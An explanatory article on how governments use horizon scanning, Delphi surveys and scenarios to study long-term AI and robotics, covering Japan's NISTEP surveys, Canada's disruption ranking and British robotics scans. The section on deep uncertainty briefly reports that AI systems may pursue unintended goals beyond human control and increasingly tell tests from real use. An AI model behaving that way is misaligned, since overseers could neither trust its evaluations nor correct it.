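# How governments scan for the long-term risks and opportunities of AI and robotics

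## What government horizon scanning is and how it works

Horizon scanning is a systematic search of information for early signs of threats, opportunities and emerging issues. It is part of foresight, the organised use of methods such as scanning and scenarios to explore possible futures and inform present decisions. Governments use these methods to look beyond the next budget and the next election. For decades, some have used them to study how robots and artificial intelligence (AI), software that performs tasks that otherwise require human thought, might affect work, security, care and public life over the long run.

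Several kinds of public body do horizon scanning. Science offices advise ministers on research and technology. Britain's, the Government Office for Science, also trains civil servants in foresight and runs a technology scanning service. Emergency planners, who in Britain work in the Cabinet Office at the centre of government, look for emergencies they may one day have to respond to. In the United States, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the spy agencies, publishes a long-term outlook called *Global Trends*. Parliaments employ their own researchers so that members need not depend on ministers' analysis. Among international bodies, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, has brought government practitioners together every year since 2014, and the European Union's institutions share a network that looks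 for early signs of change, according to the OECD. Practice varies a good deal. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* draws on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025, some by a single government unit and some by international initiatives.

### How foresight differs from forecasting

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, often with a range or a probability. Most forecasting models project past data forward. An analyst can vary an assumption, such as economic growth, to get high, middle and low projections, but all three assume that the system itself will keep working the same way. The Government Office for Science therefore warns in *The Futures Toolkit* (2024) that such models become less reliable over the longer term. For example, a model of care-home staffing based on twenty years of payroll data does not account for a robot that can lift a resident out of bed.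 Foresight allows for changes in the system itself, so it produces several possible futures rather than one.

Horizon scanners look for weak signals, which are early, ambiguous signs of change that may become important. A trend is further along, and people can already see the pattern. The Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* describes weak signals as background noise at first, which may turn out to be part of a pattern once somebody connects them with other information. A scanner who records a weak signal is claiming only that it deserves a second look, not predicting what will happen.

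A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, which planners use to test their plans rather than to predict what will happen. They usually write four, set ten or twenty years ahead. They don't expect any one of the four to come true in full, though parts of several may. This makes scenarios hard to judge for accuracy. If a forecaster predicts an event for 2020 and it happens in 2030, the forecast was ten years off, but a scenario writer can always reply that the story was only a possibility. A fairer test is whether the set included something like what happened and whether it helped anyone plan better.

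The Delphi survey comes closest to a forecast. Experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and may revise their own over several rounds. Anonymity keeps the most eminent expert from deciding the outcome by reputation. In the version that the Government Office for Science recommends, 12 to 16 experts each name about ten issues in reply to an open question. The organisers merge the duplicates and send the list back, and each expert picks the ten that matter most. The experts then score roughly the top 40% by importance, and sometimes by urgency too. The exercise takes three to six months. Panels can be much larger. Britain's Food Standards Agency invited 300 people to consider how the country's food system might change over ten years.

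Organisers can also ask a Delphi panel when something will happen, which produces a forecast based on pooled judgement instead of a model. Agreement in the last round is weak evidence that the panel is right. Panellists who see the majority view may move towards it only because most others hold it.

The UK government's *Review of Cross-Government Horizon Scanning*, prepared for the Cabinet Secretary in 2013, found no agreed definition of horizon scanning across government. Practitioners meant one tool among several, while the senior people who read their work meant any analysis that looked beyond the present. The review suggested that this confusion might help to explain why earlier attempts to bring scanning into decisions had failed. It defined horizon scanning as "a systematic examination of information" to identify threats, risks, emerging issues and opportunities beyond the parliamentary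 term.

Departments still quote that definition, but usage was slow to match it. Three years later, Civil Service Quarterly's *Horizon scanning* (2016) said the government used the term for "a whole range of techniques". The Government Office for Science's *Futures, Foresight and Emerging Technologies* page now describes it as "one specific technique". Cuhls (2019), in *Horizon Scanning in Foresight*, gives a good reason to keep to the narrow sense. Scanning comes at the start of a longer process and involves no debate or strategy building, so a department can do it for years without making any decisions.

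### One signal through a scan

The following example illustrates the steps. Its ministry, insurer, care homes and robot are invented.

A scan begins with a scoping question that sets the subject, the decision the scan should inform and the planning horizon, or how far ahead the scan looks. The Government Office for Science points out that a team asking a narrow question about the future of the car will probably miss changes that a team asking a broader question about mobility would catch. A health ministry, for example, might ask how robots could change the care of older people by 2045, and what this means for the training of care staff. The second part of the question is more valuable because it points to an official who will have to act on the answer.

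Next the ministry recruits scanners from different backgrounds, perhaps ten to begin with. They read beyond their usual sources, including foreign newspapers, trade journals, academic papers, blogs and other people's scans. Software, including AI, can do some of the collecting. Each scanner writes one page a week on a single item, explaining what it is, how it relates to the question and why it might matter. Ten scanners produce sixty pages in six weeks. One of them finds a four-line notice in an insurance journal saying that a small regional insurer will lower its premiums for three care homes that let a mobile robot do the night rounds. This is a very weak signal. It involves only three homes and one insurer, there is no data on how the residents fare, and it may be a publicity stunt. She files it anyway, with the date, the link and a guess at the timescale, because scanners should err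 on the side of including things.

The team then sorts the pages it has collected. Many teams use a checklist called PESTLE (political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental), which helps them spot gaps, such as having sixty pages about gadgets and none about law. The insurer's notice about a discount goes under "economic", even though it involves a robot. The team also groups the pages by themes that emerge from them, and puts the notice with two other items. One is about care homes in a rural county that cannot fill their night shifts, and the other is about a robot maker that has begun to lease its machines by the month. Together, the three items suggest that the cost of night care may determine how fast homes adopt robots, more than any advance in what the robots can do.

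The team then scores each item using two grids from the British toolkit. The first grid plots likelihood against impact. Items high on both are vital for planning and items low on both get no priority, though the toolkit also tells teams to keep some unlikely items that would have a large impact. The second grid plots importance against the certainty of the outcome. An ageing population is important and fairly certain, so the ministry should act on it now. It can track or set aside unimportant matters. Whether robots will take over night care is important but highly uncertain, which makes it a "critical uncertainty". The team uses these critical uncertainties to build scenarios.

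The two grids can give different results for the same item, and not everybody accepts the first grid. According to the OECD's *Futures & Foresight* page, foresight methods do not attempt to quantify probability or impact; practitioners choose signals for their power to challenge what an organisation already believes. The OECD's approach is surely right for the night-round robot. Nobody in the room has any basis for estimating its likelihood, and a guess of "low" would push it down the list without evidence.

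To interpret the signal, the team can draw a futures wheel, a diagram with the change at the centre, its immediate effects in a ring around it, and the effects of those effects further out. On this wheel, homes with robots first roster fewer people at night. Some years later fewer people train for night work, and later still a fault at one supplier leaves hundreds of homes with no one who knows how to take over. The wheel also shows benefits, with staff moving to the daytime, when residents want company, and homes that could not recruit staying open.

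The team then picks two critical uncertainties as axes. Here they might be whether the robots become cheap and dependable, and whether families accept them in intimate care. Combining the two ends of each axis gives four scenarios. (Morphological analysis, another way to build scenarios, combines more than two uncertainties.) The team can then stress-test a policy, which means checking how it would perform in each scenario. The ministry's plan to pay for 5,000 new training places in night care holds up in the three scenarios where the robots are unreliable, unwelcome or both. In the fourth, the ministry trains people for jobs that homes no longer offer. A course that covers day and night work, together with a rule that every home keeps somebody able to step in, would do tolerably in all four.

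Finally, the finding has to reach the person who controls the training budget, and many British scans have failed at this point. The ministry's team should send that official a page or two on what may be changing, what to decide now, and what would show that the change is speeding up, such as a national insurer copying the discount. It would be better still to involve the official from the start. Even then, the Government Office for Science concedes that it is hard to prove afterwards that a good decision came from the futures work, because the official may have been about to change the course anyway.

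### Risk and deep uncertainty

Once robots had done night rounds for some years, the hypothetical insurer could count the accidents and set a fair premium. The danger would then be a risk in the strict sense, meaning that analysts could estimate both its probability and its impact. River floods are a risk of this kind. Engineers have long records of water levels and the physics doesn't change, so they can say with some confidence how high a once-in-a-century flood will rise. The economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable risk from uncertainty in 1921, and the distinction is still used.

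Deep uncertainty is a situation in which the probabilities, and perhaps the range of possible outcomes, are unknown or disputed. RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the American government, gives a more detailed definition in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*. Under that definition, deep uncertainty exists when experts or interested parties do not know, or cannot agree on, any of the following: how the main forces in a system relate to one another, what probabilities to give the key variables, or how to value the outcomes. The last is easy to overlook, but two ministers could agree on every fact about care robots and still disagree about whether it is a good result for someone to spend the night safely but with nobody to talk to.

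The boundary is gradual. *Deep Uncertainty*, a set of university lecture notes, describes a range that starts with a single fixed number. Next come probabilities based on long records, as with storm surges, and probabilities based on expert judgement, as with the future price of carbon. At the far end are cases where analysts cannot reliably quantify the odds at all, such as the long-term effect of AI on society and the economy. *Deep Uncertainty* also argues that "objective" and "subjective" probabilities are not really different, since an analyst has to make assumptions either way.

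### Why advanced AI is mostly a case of deep uncertainty

Official work on the subject repeatedly uses three terms. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the systems it covers change with every major release. A general-purpose system can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text, producing images and programming. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that would match or exceed people across most or all cognitive tasks. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control and people cannot easily regain it. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) describes the danger as systems that pursue goals people did not intend, in ways that are hard to detect or interrupt.

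Definitions of AGI differ, and the differences can affect the advice that governments receive. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) gives a strict definition, a system that can perform any intellectual task a human can. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the development of AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they took AGI to be. Those who thought AGI would give a decisive advantage to whoever built it first wanted a more aggressive response that would cut short the government's normal procedures. Experts on a panel who are asked for the odds of AGI may likewise be estimating the odds of different things.

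Even with an agreed definition of AGI, there is very little record to work from, since there are no past AGI failures to count. For existing AI systems, evidence of harm arrives slowly while the systems change quickly. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the result an "evidence dilemma" because governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those that wait may leave people exposed. Testing only partly fills the gap. Models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous capability.

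The limited historical record on AI goes out of date quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI systems could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. They consider it plausible that progress through 2030 will slow or level off, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. A ministry would want quite different plans for a slowdown than for a dramatic acceleration.

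The effects also depend on what people choose to do. Companies have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, but could change their plans. Legislators may restrict some uses and subsidise others. Unlike a flood warning, which saves lives but doesn't lower the river, an official warning about AI can change the development it describes if a government or company acts on it.

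Some parts of the subject are easier to quantify. Criminals already use AI for fraud and blackmail, and with better data than now exist, officials could estimate the losses much as they do for other crimes. Despite deep uncertainty, forecasters also regularly put probabilities on advanced AI, and Bengio and colleagues drew on such forecasts themselves. But well-informed people give very different numbers, and no record exists that could settle which of them is right. Still, a minister who gets no number from the experts will make one up, probably a worse one. That is a good argument for asking many experts and showing the minister how widely their answers differ.

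## Surveys of experts in Japan and Canada

Japan's Science and Technology Agency began a national Delphi survey of experts on the future of technology in the early 1970s, and a new edition has appeared about every five years since. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), part of the science ministry, took over with the fifth survey in 1992 and published the twelfth in 2025. No other country has kept up such a series without a break, according to *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* by NISTEP researcher Yokoo (2011). Japan therefore has half a century of dated expert forecasts that later experts can check against events.

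The surveys also inform policy. NISTEP ran the eighth survey in direct contact with the officials preparing the government's next Science and Technology Basic Plan, which guides public research.

### How the Japanese survey works

Panels of specialists first write a list of topics. Each topic is a sentence that describes an advance and the stage it should have reached: an explanation of some phenomenon, a working technology, practical use or widespread use. One topic in the 1992 survey was the extensive use of room-temperature superconductors in industrial products. For the eleventh survey, in 2019, seven panels with 74 members drew on the 923 topics of the previous survey, suggestions from learned societies and 233 early signs of change from NISTEP's own horizon scanning. They settled on 702 topics, according to NISTEP.

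The twelfth survey covered about 836 topics, with a planning horizon of about thirty years, to 2055. In its invitation, *第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第１回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い* (2024), NISTEP asked experts to rate each topic's importance and Japan's position relative to other countries, say when it would be realised, and name what Japan should tackle first to realise it. The first round ran for six weeks in the summer of 2024. A second round put the same questions to those who had answered the first.

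For each topic, NISTEP puts the experts' dates in order from earliest to latest and uses the middle one, the median, as the expected date. It also gives the dates a quarter and three quarters of the way through the list to show how far the experts disagreed. The range usually narrows in the second round, after the experts have seen these results.

In *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, Yokoo and Koshiba examined how the second round changed the results of the tenth survey. Opinions converged most on timing, and for about a fifth of the topics the expected date moved two or three years later. Experts may be a little too hopeful when they answer alone, but it is equally possible that they defer to cautious colleagues. We can't tell which from the change in date.

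It is easy to read too much into a single expected date. The 1971 survey gave 2000 as the date for a technique to produce genetically identical laboratory animals. *過去の予測調査に挙げられた科学技術は実現したのか* (横尾, 2010), the Japanese original of Yokoo's article, suggests a much weaker reading, that about half of the experts thought the technique possible in the long run.

### AI and robots across the editions

The surveys cover every field of technology, and the number of AI topics in them has risen and fallen. Two NISTEP researchers, Kishimoto and Tomizawa, searched the roughly 10,000 topics in all twelve editions for the Japanese and English terms for AI and found 122 matching topics. They report the results in 岸本 and 富澤 (2025), in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*. The first three surveys had none, the fourth, in 1987, had 13, and the fifth had 14. The number then fell to ten in 1997, five in 2001, one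 in 2005 and none in the ninth survey of 2010, before rising to six in 2015, 29 in 2019 and 44 in 2025.

These numbers follow the booms in AI research, which Kishimoto and Tomizawa date from 1980 and from 2010. Since panels write their topics a few years before publication, the panels of the early 1980s were reacting to a boom already under way. Those of the late 2000s, just before the most important boom so far, did not name AI at all. A keyword search misses topics about robots or automatic control that don't use the term, so the panels neglected the subject less than a zero suggests. Still, the counts are poor evidence that panels of specialists can foresee a change of direction.

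Results for individual topics are more mixed. The 1987 and 1992 surveys both included a topic on AI that imitates the brain's thought processes. The 1992 experts expected someone to develop it by 2017. At the end of 2009, a panel judged the topic "partially realized", making it one of thirteen that had supposedly arrived more than five years early. Yokoo does not name a system that justified this judgement. The panels that assessed the topics were part of the ninth survey, which had no topic naming AI.

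Another topic was programming by voice, which would make computers easier to use. Experts in the 1977 survey expected it in 1996. In 2009 the panels judged it unrealised and gave "low needs" as the reason. Today people describe a program to an AI system in ordinary language, typed or spoken, and the system writes the code. The 1977 experts were decades too early, but the 2009 panels were probably wrong about the need, because people had little use for the technology only while it worked badly.

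The forecast date for city traffic control kept slipping. The 1971 survey forecast that by 1983 large cities would have a system that guided vehicles and kept traffic flowing smoothly. The next survey moved the date to 1996. Later versions of the topic, with somewhat different wording, gave dates of 1997, 1998 and 2003. Each forecast put the system eleven to nineteen years away. In 2009 the panels counted the 1982 version as partly realised, but Yokoo still lists traffic control among the failures. By then the ninth survey had broken the problem into smaller ones, such as automated driving on expressways.

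For most other AI topics, Kishimoto and Tomizawa give importance scores without dates, which show how opinion changed. Remote-controlled farm robots scored 62 in 1992 and 58 in 2001. In 2019, robots to relieve the shortage of farm workers scored 89, the highest of any AI topic in that survey. A computer workstation to stand in for a secretary scored 61 in 1987 and 53 in 1992. In 2025, a similar idea, a personal AI that would act as family doctor, tutor, trainer and secretary, scored 76.

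Most of the 2025 topics describe things Japan might want to achieve, such as using AI to create jobs and halve working hours, which scored 86. A few concern dangers. Preventing the spread of false information scored 85, and measures to deal with the arrival of AI that surpasses humans scored 78. General-purpose AI that performs at least as well as specialists scored 79. The experts thus gave superhuman AI slightly less weight than better tools for comparing infrastructure designs, which scored 86. This may be a considered judgement, but it may also reflect the questionnaire's format, which lists hundreds of separate technologies and includes AI that could change all the others as a single entry.

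### How many topics came true

For the ninth survey, twelve panels of experts discussed every topic from the first five surveys and classed each as "fully realized", "partially realized" or "not realized". Yokoo reports that about 70% were at least partially realized by the end of 2009. Information and communications technology had a high share of fully realized topics, while transport and energy did badly. There is no separate result for robotics.

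The surveys had some impressive successes in information technology. In 1971 experts expected a worldwide real-time network for travel and hotel reservations by 1980, and direct access to overseas databanks by 1987. In 1992 they expected people to be searching electronic libraries of text, pictures and film by 2005. None of these topics mentioned the internet, and the experts were much better at predicting services than the technology behind them. For example, they expected an international network based on ISDN, a digital telephone standard, to reach almost every country by 2004, but another technology took its place. Rival technologies accounted for about 30% of the failed forecasts about communications in the fourth and fifth surveys.

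The 70% figure looks less impressive when the two kinds of success are counted separately. *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011), a study by Japan's Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所), gives the panels' judgements about twenty years after each survey.

| Survey | Topics | Year of check | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 644 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
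| Second (1977) | 656 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third (1982) | 800 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth (1987) | 1,071 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 1,149 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

After twenty years, fewer than one topic in five had fully come true. Most of the successes were partial, and partial success was loosely defined. A topic could qualify if some of its contents had come about, or if it had come true on one reading of its wording but not another. A vague topic is therefore more likely to count as a success than a precise one. But the panels were sometimes strict. In 2009, when millions of people read the news online, they counted a 1987 topic on electronic newspapers as a failure because it specified delivery by satellite or broadcast.

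The topics in Japan's surveys changed over time, so the falling share of full successes doesn't show that the experts were getting worse at forecasting. About 24% of the topics in the first survey had relatively early expected dates, against less than 2% in the fifth, so a check after twenty years came earlier relative to the expected dates in the later survey. The share of topics about widespread use also rose from 19% to 27%. These depend on social conditions as well as engineering, and the Institute for Future Engineering notes that judges find them hard to assess and often rate them "partly" realised. The few fully realised topics from the fifth survey were ones that experts had rated highly important, which was less true of the first survey.

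NISTEP later commissioned a more careful check from the same institute. 未来工学研究所's *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023) assessed 1,596 topics, most of them from the sixth and seventh surveys, along with 147 earlier failures from the fifth. The institute's staff looked for evidence in press releases and news reports, sent doubtful cases to NISTEP's network of experts, and put the results to people experienced in such surveys. The combined rate was again about 70%. Requiring evidence makes this result more reliable than one based on panel discussion alone, but the categories were no stricter. A topic with an unclear definition could still count as partly realised if it had come true to some extent.

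Neither of these rates measures timing. Yokoo explains that the panels did not compare expected with actual dates because it is often hard to establish when something was realised. A topic that experts expected to be realised in 1980 but that was realised in 2008 therefore counts as a success. A forecast that was wrong by 28 years would not have helped a ministry decide when to retrain workers or pass a law.

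The rates also cover only the technologies that the surveys asked about. If a panel lists 800 technologies but misses the one that changes daily life, its score doesn't fall. Yokoo concedes that the surveys may have missed important technologies. Nor are the rates compared with those of a simple rule, such as assuming that whatever laboratories are already working on will arrive within thirty years, so nobody can say how much of the 70% reflects insight. The surveys may even have helped some forecasts come true, since the government uses them to decide which research to fund.

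### Canada's ranking of disruptions

In 2024, Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight centre, used a survey to help decision-makers choose which possible disruptions to prepare for first. According to Futuribles, a French foresight organisation, the staff compiled 35 plausible disruptions from published work, interviews with experts and policymakers, and workshops with futurists. They sorted these into five domains: society, the economy, the environment, politics and geopolitics, and health.

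Policy Horizons Canada's *Disruptions on the Horizon* describes each disruption in the present tense, as if it had already happened. In a survey, about 500 people from inside and outside the federal government judged how likely each disruption was, how much impact it would have, when it could occur and which other disruptions it would make more likely.

The published top ten ranks disruptions by a combination of likelihood and impact. "Artificial intelligence runs wild" came sixth, with an estimate that it could happen in six years, around 2030, according to KION, an American television station. AI also contributed to the top-ranked disruption, "People cannot tell what is true and what is not". Canadian Government Executive (2025), a magazine for public managers, quotes a description of this disruption in which content made by people and by AI floods the information ecosystem and nobody knows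 whom to trust. Cyberattacks that disable critical infrastructure came fourth, with an estimate of four years.

The Canadian experts estimated when a disruption could occur, which is a weaker claim than the Japanese experts' estimates of when they expected an advance. Many things could occur in 2030 that most people don't expect. The Canadian estimates will also be hard to check, because reasonable people might disagree in 2030 about whether AI had run wild in Canada, just as Japanese panels could argue about whether a machine imitated human thought.

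The combined score can rate a likely nuisance and an unlikely catastrophe the same, though they call for different preparations. For AI, the likelihood half of the score also rests on the kind of guess that the OECD's foresight practitioners avoid making. The respondents were a broad group of stakeholders, colleagues and foresight experts, so AI's sixth place mostly shows how worried informed people around government were in 2024. The ranking is still useful, since a minister could reasonably ask which department has a plan for each of the ten.

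The question about how disruptions are connected is probably the most useful part of the exercise. A department that plans only for overwhelmed emergency services, third on the list, may assume that the public will believe official warnings. If people can no longer tell what is true, that assumption fails, and the department needs another way to reach them. Officials can work through a connection like this without deciding how likely either disruption is.

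### How far to trust experts on AI

It is too early to score the Japanese forecasts from the current AI boom as earlier panels scored the first five surveys. If NISTEP again waits twenty years, it will check the 2019 survey in about 2039 and the 2025 survey in about 2045, after governments have had to make most of their decisions on AI.

The older record gives little reason for confidence in forecasts about AI in particular. Panels lost interest in AI shortly before it took off, and the 2009 verdict on brain-like AI suggests that experts could not agree on clear terms even for what had already happened. A survey every five years is also slow for this field. The second round of the twelfth survey was due to close in September 2024. AI systems can now complete much longer programming tasks than they could then, so an expert who answered that round might well give a different date today.

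One objection to these surveys is that the experts share blind spots, because they read the same journals and attend the same conferences. NISTEP's recruiting may add to this, because its core respondents belong to a standing network and it finds others through organisations that panel members recommend. The Delphi method can then hide the few who disagree, since a median barely moves when a few people give very different dates. The clearest case is the cloning of livestock from body cells, which experts in the sixth survey expected in 2015. They had answered just before February 1997, when scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. Anyone who had expected it within the year would have barely changed the published result.

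Experts may also benefit from being optimistic. A robotics researcher who calls care robots important and achievable helps make the case for funding them. Some Japanese forecasts fit this suspicion. In one survey after another, experts expected a treatment to stop cancers from spreading in 15 to 20 years, and in 2010 they still put its general use in 2032. But many other forecasts were too pessimistic. Of the topics that experts expected to come true only after the twenty-year check, panels found that 20 to 30% had already been at least partly realised. In the life sciences, the 1992 survey had 46 topics with expected dates after 2010, and the panels judged that 29 of them had been at least partly realised by the end of 2009.

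Lenient judging may explain some of those early arrivals, but a government still could not correct the forecasts by adding ten years to every date. The Japanese version of Yokoo's article warns that in fields open to breakthroughs, it would be dangerous to take comfort from a forecast that something is a long way off. AI is now such a field, so an expected date of 2045 for some dangerous capability would be a poor reason to wait until 2040 to address it.

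Governments still do better with surveys than without them. A minister who consults only one adviser is limited by that adviser's blind spots and usually has no written record of the advice, while a survey of several thousand people produces predicted dates that others can check. The Japanese reviews of failed topics also recorded whether each had failed because of technical difficulty, cost, social obstacles, a rival technology or lack of demand. Officials can use those reasons even when the predicted date was wrong.

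Organisers can reduce some of these weaknesses. For its tenth survey, NISTEP analysed the variety of opinions before they converged, so that unusual views could count. Panels could also include people from outside the field and word topics so that a stranger could judge whether they had happened. For instance, a Canadian survey could replace the question of when AI might run wild with whether, by the end of 2030, an AI system will have interrupted an essential public service for more than a day without anyone telling it to. People could still disagree about the odds, but they could check the answer in January 2031.

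## British scans of robotics from 2006 to 2014

Britain's Horizon Scanning Centre, which the government founded in 2005, looked for issues that people might not have identified yet, whereas the Japanese and Canadian surveys asked experts to judge a prepared list of topics. The centre was part of the Office of Science and Innovation, a forerunner of the Government Office for Science. In December 2006 it published the Sigma and Delta scans, a set of 246 short papers on what might change over the next fifty years. One was about whether robots might someday have rights, and some newspapers reported it as a prediction that they would.

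### The Sigma and Delta scans

The centre commissioned the papers from the Institute for the Future, an American research group, and from a partnership between Outsights, a management consultancy, and Ipsos MORI, an opinion research company. The Register's *Thinktank kicks off robotic civil rights debate* counts 270 papers and reports that the Outsights team started with authoritative sources on existing trends, then added journals, blogs and interviews with people it considered leading thinkers.

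The subjects ranged from the Gulf Stream and the economic rise of India to nanotechnology and drugs that might greatly lengthen life. Another paper, summarised in *Rights for robots* on the Israeli science site Hayadan, dealt with computers that advise people on decisions. The paper suggested that software which already told drivers where to turn might later help people decide whether to have a child. It also warned that such systems could become too complex to understand and too important to turn off, so that a virus could stop many social systems from working. This was a useful warning for 2006, since dependence on systems that nobody fully understands is now a standard worry about AI. Much of the press at the time wrote about robot voters instead.

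### The argument of the robot-rights paper

"Robo-rights: Utopian dream or rise of the machines?" was only about 700 words long. Its central claim was that if artificial intelligence was achieved and widely deployed, or if robots could reproduce and improve themselves, "calls may be made for human rights to be extended to ..." (quoted in InformationWeek's *Robots Will Get Same Rights As Humans*). Governments might balance those rights with duties, including voting, paying taxes and perhaps compulsory military service. A state that granted full rights would owe robots income support, housing and possibly "robo-healthcare" to repair them.

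The authors thought robots could raise output and make society richer if governments managed the change correctly. The environment might suffer first, because large numbers of robots would use energy and produce waste. The authors also expected arguments about how humans, animals and robots rank against one another, and thought advanced robots might encourage people to see the human brain as a special type of computer.

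The paper gave the issue one star out of three for likelihood and a timescale of 21 to 50 years or more. That period begins in 2027, so it is too early to call the paper wrong.

This condition is strange, because neither intelligence nor the ability to copy itself obviously gives a machine a claim to rights. Computer viruses copy themselves, and nobody thinks they have rights. Henrik Christensen, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, gave a better reason when he told the Financial Times, which had asked him about the paper, that conscious robots would want rights and probably should have them. On his view, a government would need to know whether a machine has experiences, which is much harder to determine than whether it is intelligent or common.

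The idea also dated back to at least 1988, when McNally and Inayatullah argued in *Technology, Culture and Law in the 21st Century* that there was a strong possibility of robots having rights within 25 to 50 years. Their article grew out of a futures programme run by the courts of Hawaii, which looked for issues that could have a large impact but that decision-makers knew little about. It mentioned belief systems that treat the brain as "only a special type of computer", a phrase very close to the British one. The British phrase may have come from the article, or both may have used a common expression. The expected date had slipped between the two, from a window of 2013–2038 to one of 2027–2056 or later, much as the expected date for traffic control kept moving in the Japanese surveys.

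McNally and Inayatullah had called for extending rights to robots eighteen years before the British paper said that such calls might be made one day. A claim that "calls may be made" is almost impossible to get wrong. It would have been more useful to ask what might lead a court or a parliament to take such calls seriously.

McNally and Inayatullah met many people who found robot rights absurd. They answered with the legal scholar Christopher Stone's observation that each past extension of rights to a new group had seemed unthinkable beforehand. This is a good reason for a scanner to keep an idea that colleagues laugh at, but it isn't evidence that the idea will come true, since many unthinkable things never happen. McNally and Inayatullah also wrongly expected computers made from living material to arrive in the early 1990s.

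### How a conditional became a prediction

The Financial Times reported in the body of its 2006 article that calls for rights "may" follow if artificial intelligence becomes ubiquitous, but the headline, *UK report says robots will have rights*, dropped these conditions. InformationWeek went further and said in its opening sentence that robots would get the same rights as humans in about 50 years, although it quoted the paper's conditional sentence a few lines later. techpartner.news' *UK research calls for robot rights* presented the paper as a recommendation. It also attributed to the authors the view that fully sentient robots would be commonplace by 2056, which is hard to reconcile with the rating of one star out of three.

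Dropping the word "if" left out important conditions. For robots to get rights, engineers would have to build the right kind of machines, people would have to demand rights for them, and governments would have to agree. If each step had a 50% chance, given the earlier ones, the chance of all three would be one in eight, and a headline saying that robots "will" get rights would be badly misleading.

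The journalists were only partly to blame. The paper's most quotable sentence, which several outlets repeated, described what states "will" have to do about housing and robo-healthcare once they had granted full rights. A vivid detail that depends on a long chain of assumptions sounds much more certain than it is, so scanners who want officials to take them seriously should probably leave such details out. The star rating added to the problem because nobody could tell whether one star meant a 30% chance or a 1% chance.

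### The roboticists' objections and King's defence

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, sharply criticized the paper in February 2007. In *The Rights of Robot*, Winfield (2007) judged the chance of robots having human rights within 20 to 50 years to be negligible. He argued that robots at the time had roughly the intelligence of insects and that the technical challenges of reaching human-level intelligence were enormous. He complained that the paper did not make clear whether robots would demand rights themselves or people would do so on their behalf. He found the speculation about robots voting, paying tax and drawing benefits surreal, more like a script for the cartoon *Futurama* than a government paper.

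Winfield left open the possibility that robots could one day have rights. He could imagine sentient robots that discussed art, philosophy and mathematics, felt empathy and argued for their own rights. Even then, he expected progress to be slow, because governments still do not respect human rights everywhere, more than 200 years after the modern idea of them was established.

His point about the slow spread of rights remains strong, but his confidence about the technology looks less secure. AI systems can now hold long conversations about philosophy and mathematics, two of his examples, though most of them run in data centres rather than robots and nobody has shown that any of them is sentient.

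In April 2007 Winfield and other roboticists held a public debate at the Science Museum's Dana Centre in London. Owen Holland of the University of Essex called the paper poorly informed and sensationalist, according to BBC News' *Robot future poses hard questions*. Winfield called robot rights a distraction from the question of how far society should trust autonomous robots, especially to care for people. He also asked who would be at fault if such a robot killed someone. Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield imagined police robots using water cannon on strikers, and hospitals where machines looked after old people because it was cheaper.

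Winfield worried more about autonomy than intelligence. He expected "autonomous dumb robots very soon", as IOL's *Why do you ask?* reports. A robot can injure someone without being clever, so a law on liability does not have to wait for a theory of consciousness. Lawyers made a similar complaint. SCL's *Autonomous Robots and the Law* criticises the paper for discussing pensions for robots when it should have dealt with civil liability and criminal guilt. Not everyone shared the roboticists' alarm. TechnoLlama's *Attack of the killer robots*, a post on a law blog, argues that a military drone's mistake is no more dangerous than a soldier's, and less so if engineers build in the right checks.

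The roboticists were right that liability was the better subject, because a minister could have acted on it in 2007, but they were no better at predicting when technology would arrive. *Are we safe from robots that can think for themselves?* (Camber, 2007) reported their prediction that within five years robots would be available to mind children, work in care homes and monitor prisons. Seven years later, a government-commissioned review of robotics still called the technology for social and care robots rudimentary.

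David King, the government's chief scientific adviser, defended the scans when they came out. "We're not in the business of predicting the future," he said in a statement that Slice of SciFi (2006) reproduced. He said the government needed to explore the broadest range of possibilities to prepare for the long term, and he wanted the papers to stimulate debate. The robot-rights paper did stimulate debate, prompting both the Dana Centre event and a London symposium in January 2008, BioCentre's *Robots & Rights*, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom spoke on the ethics of artificial minds.

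King's defence is partly sound, because a scan that included only likely developments would miss most surprises. But a likelihood and a timescale together amount to a forecast of sorts, and critics may fairly judge them as one. A wide search also does not excuse thin research on the items it finds. The best defence of the paper would have been an explanation of what officials should do differently because of it, which a public debate about whether robots should vote did not provide.

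### The 2014 robotics report

The Government Office for Science commissioned its next long study of robotics from the kind of people who had criticised the previous one. *Robotics Horizon* (Penders, 2014) drew on contributions from 18 specialists, most of them at British universities. One of them, Noel Sharkey, wrote on ethics.

Penders, a professor of robotics at Sheffield Hallam University, arranged the evidence by how predictable a robot's surroundings are. He began with factory robots, which work in enclosed cells where little changes. He then covered robots in fields, in the air and under water, and finally robots that work among people, where the surroundings are least predictable. He also described the history of automation in stages. Machines first replaced muscle, then reduced the need for people to watch the process constantly, and would eventually leave people only the task of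 monitoring robots that control themselves.

Penders reviewed current research and looked ahead, but gave few dates. The main time frame came from David Willetts, then the science minister, who said in 2013 that robots able to learn and take decisions would revolutionise the economy and society over the next 20 years. Penders set out the problems that engineers and officials would have to solve for this to happen.

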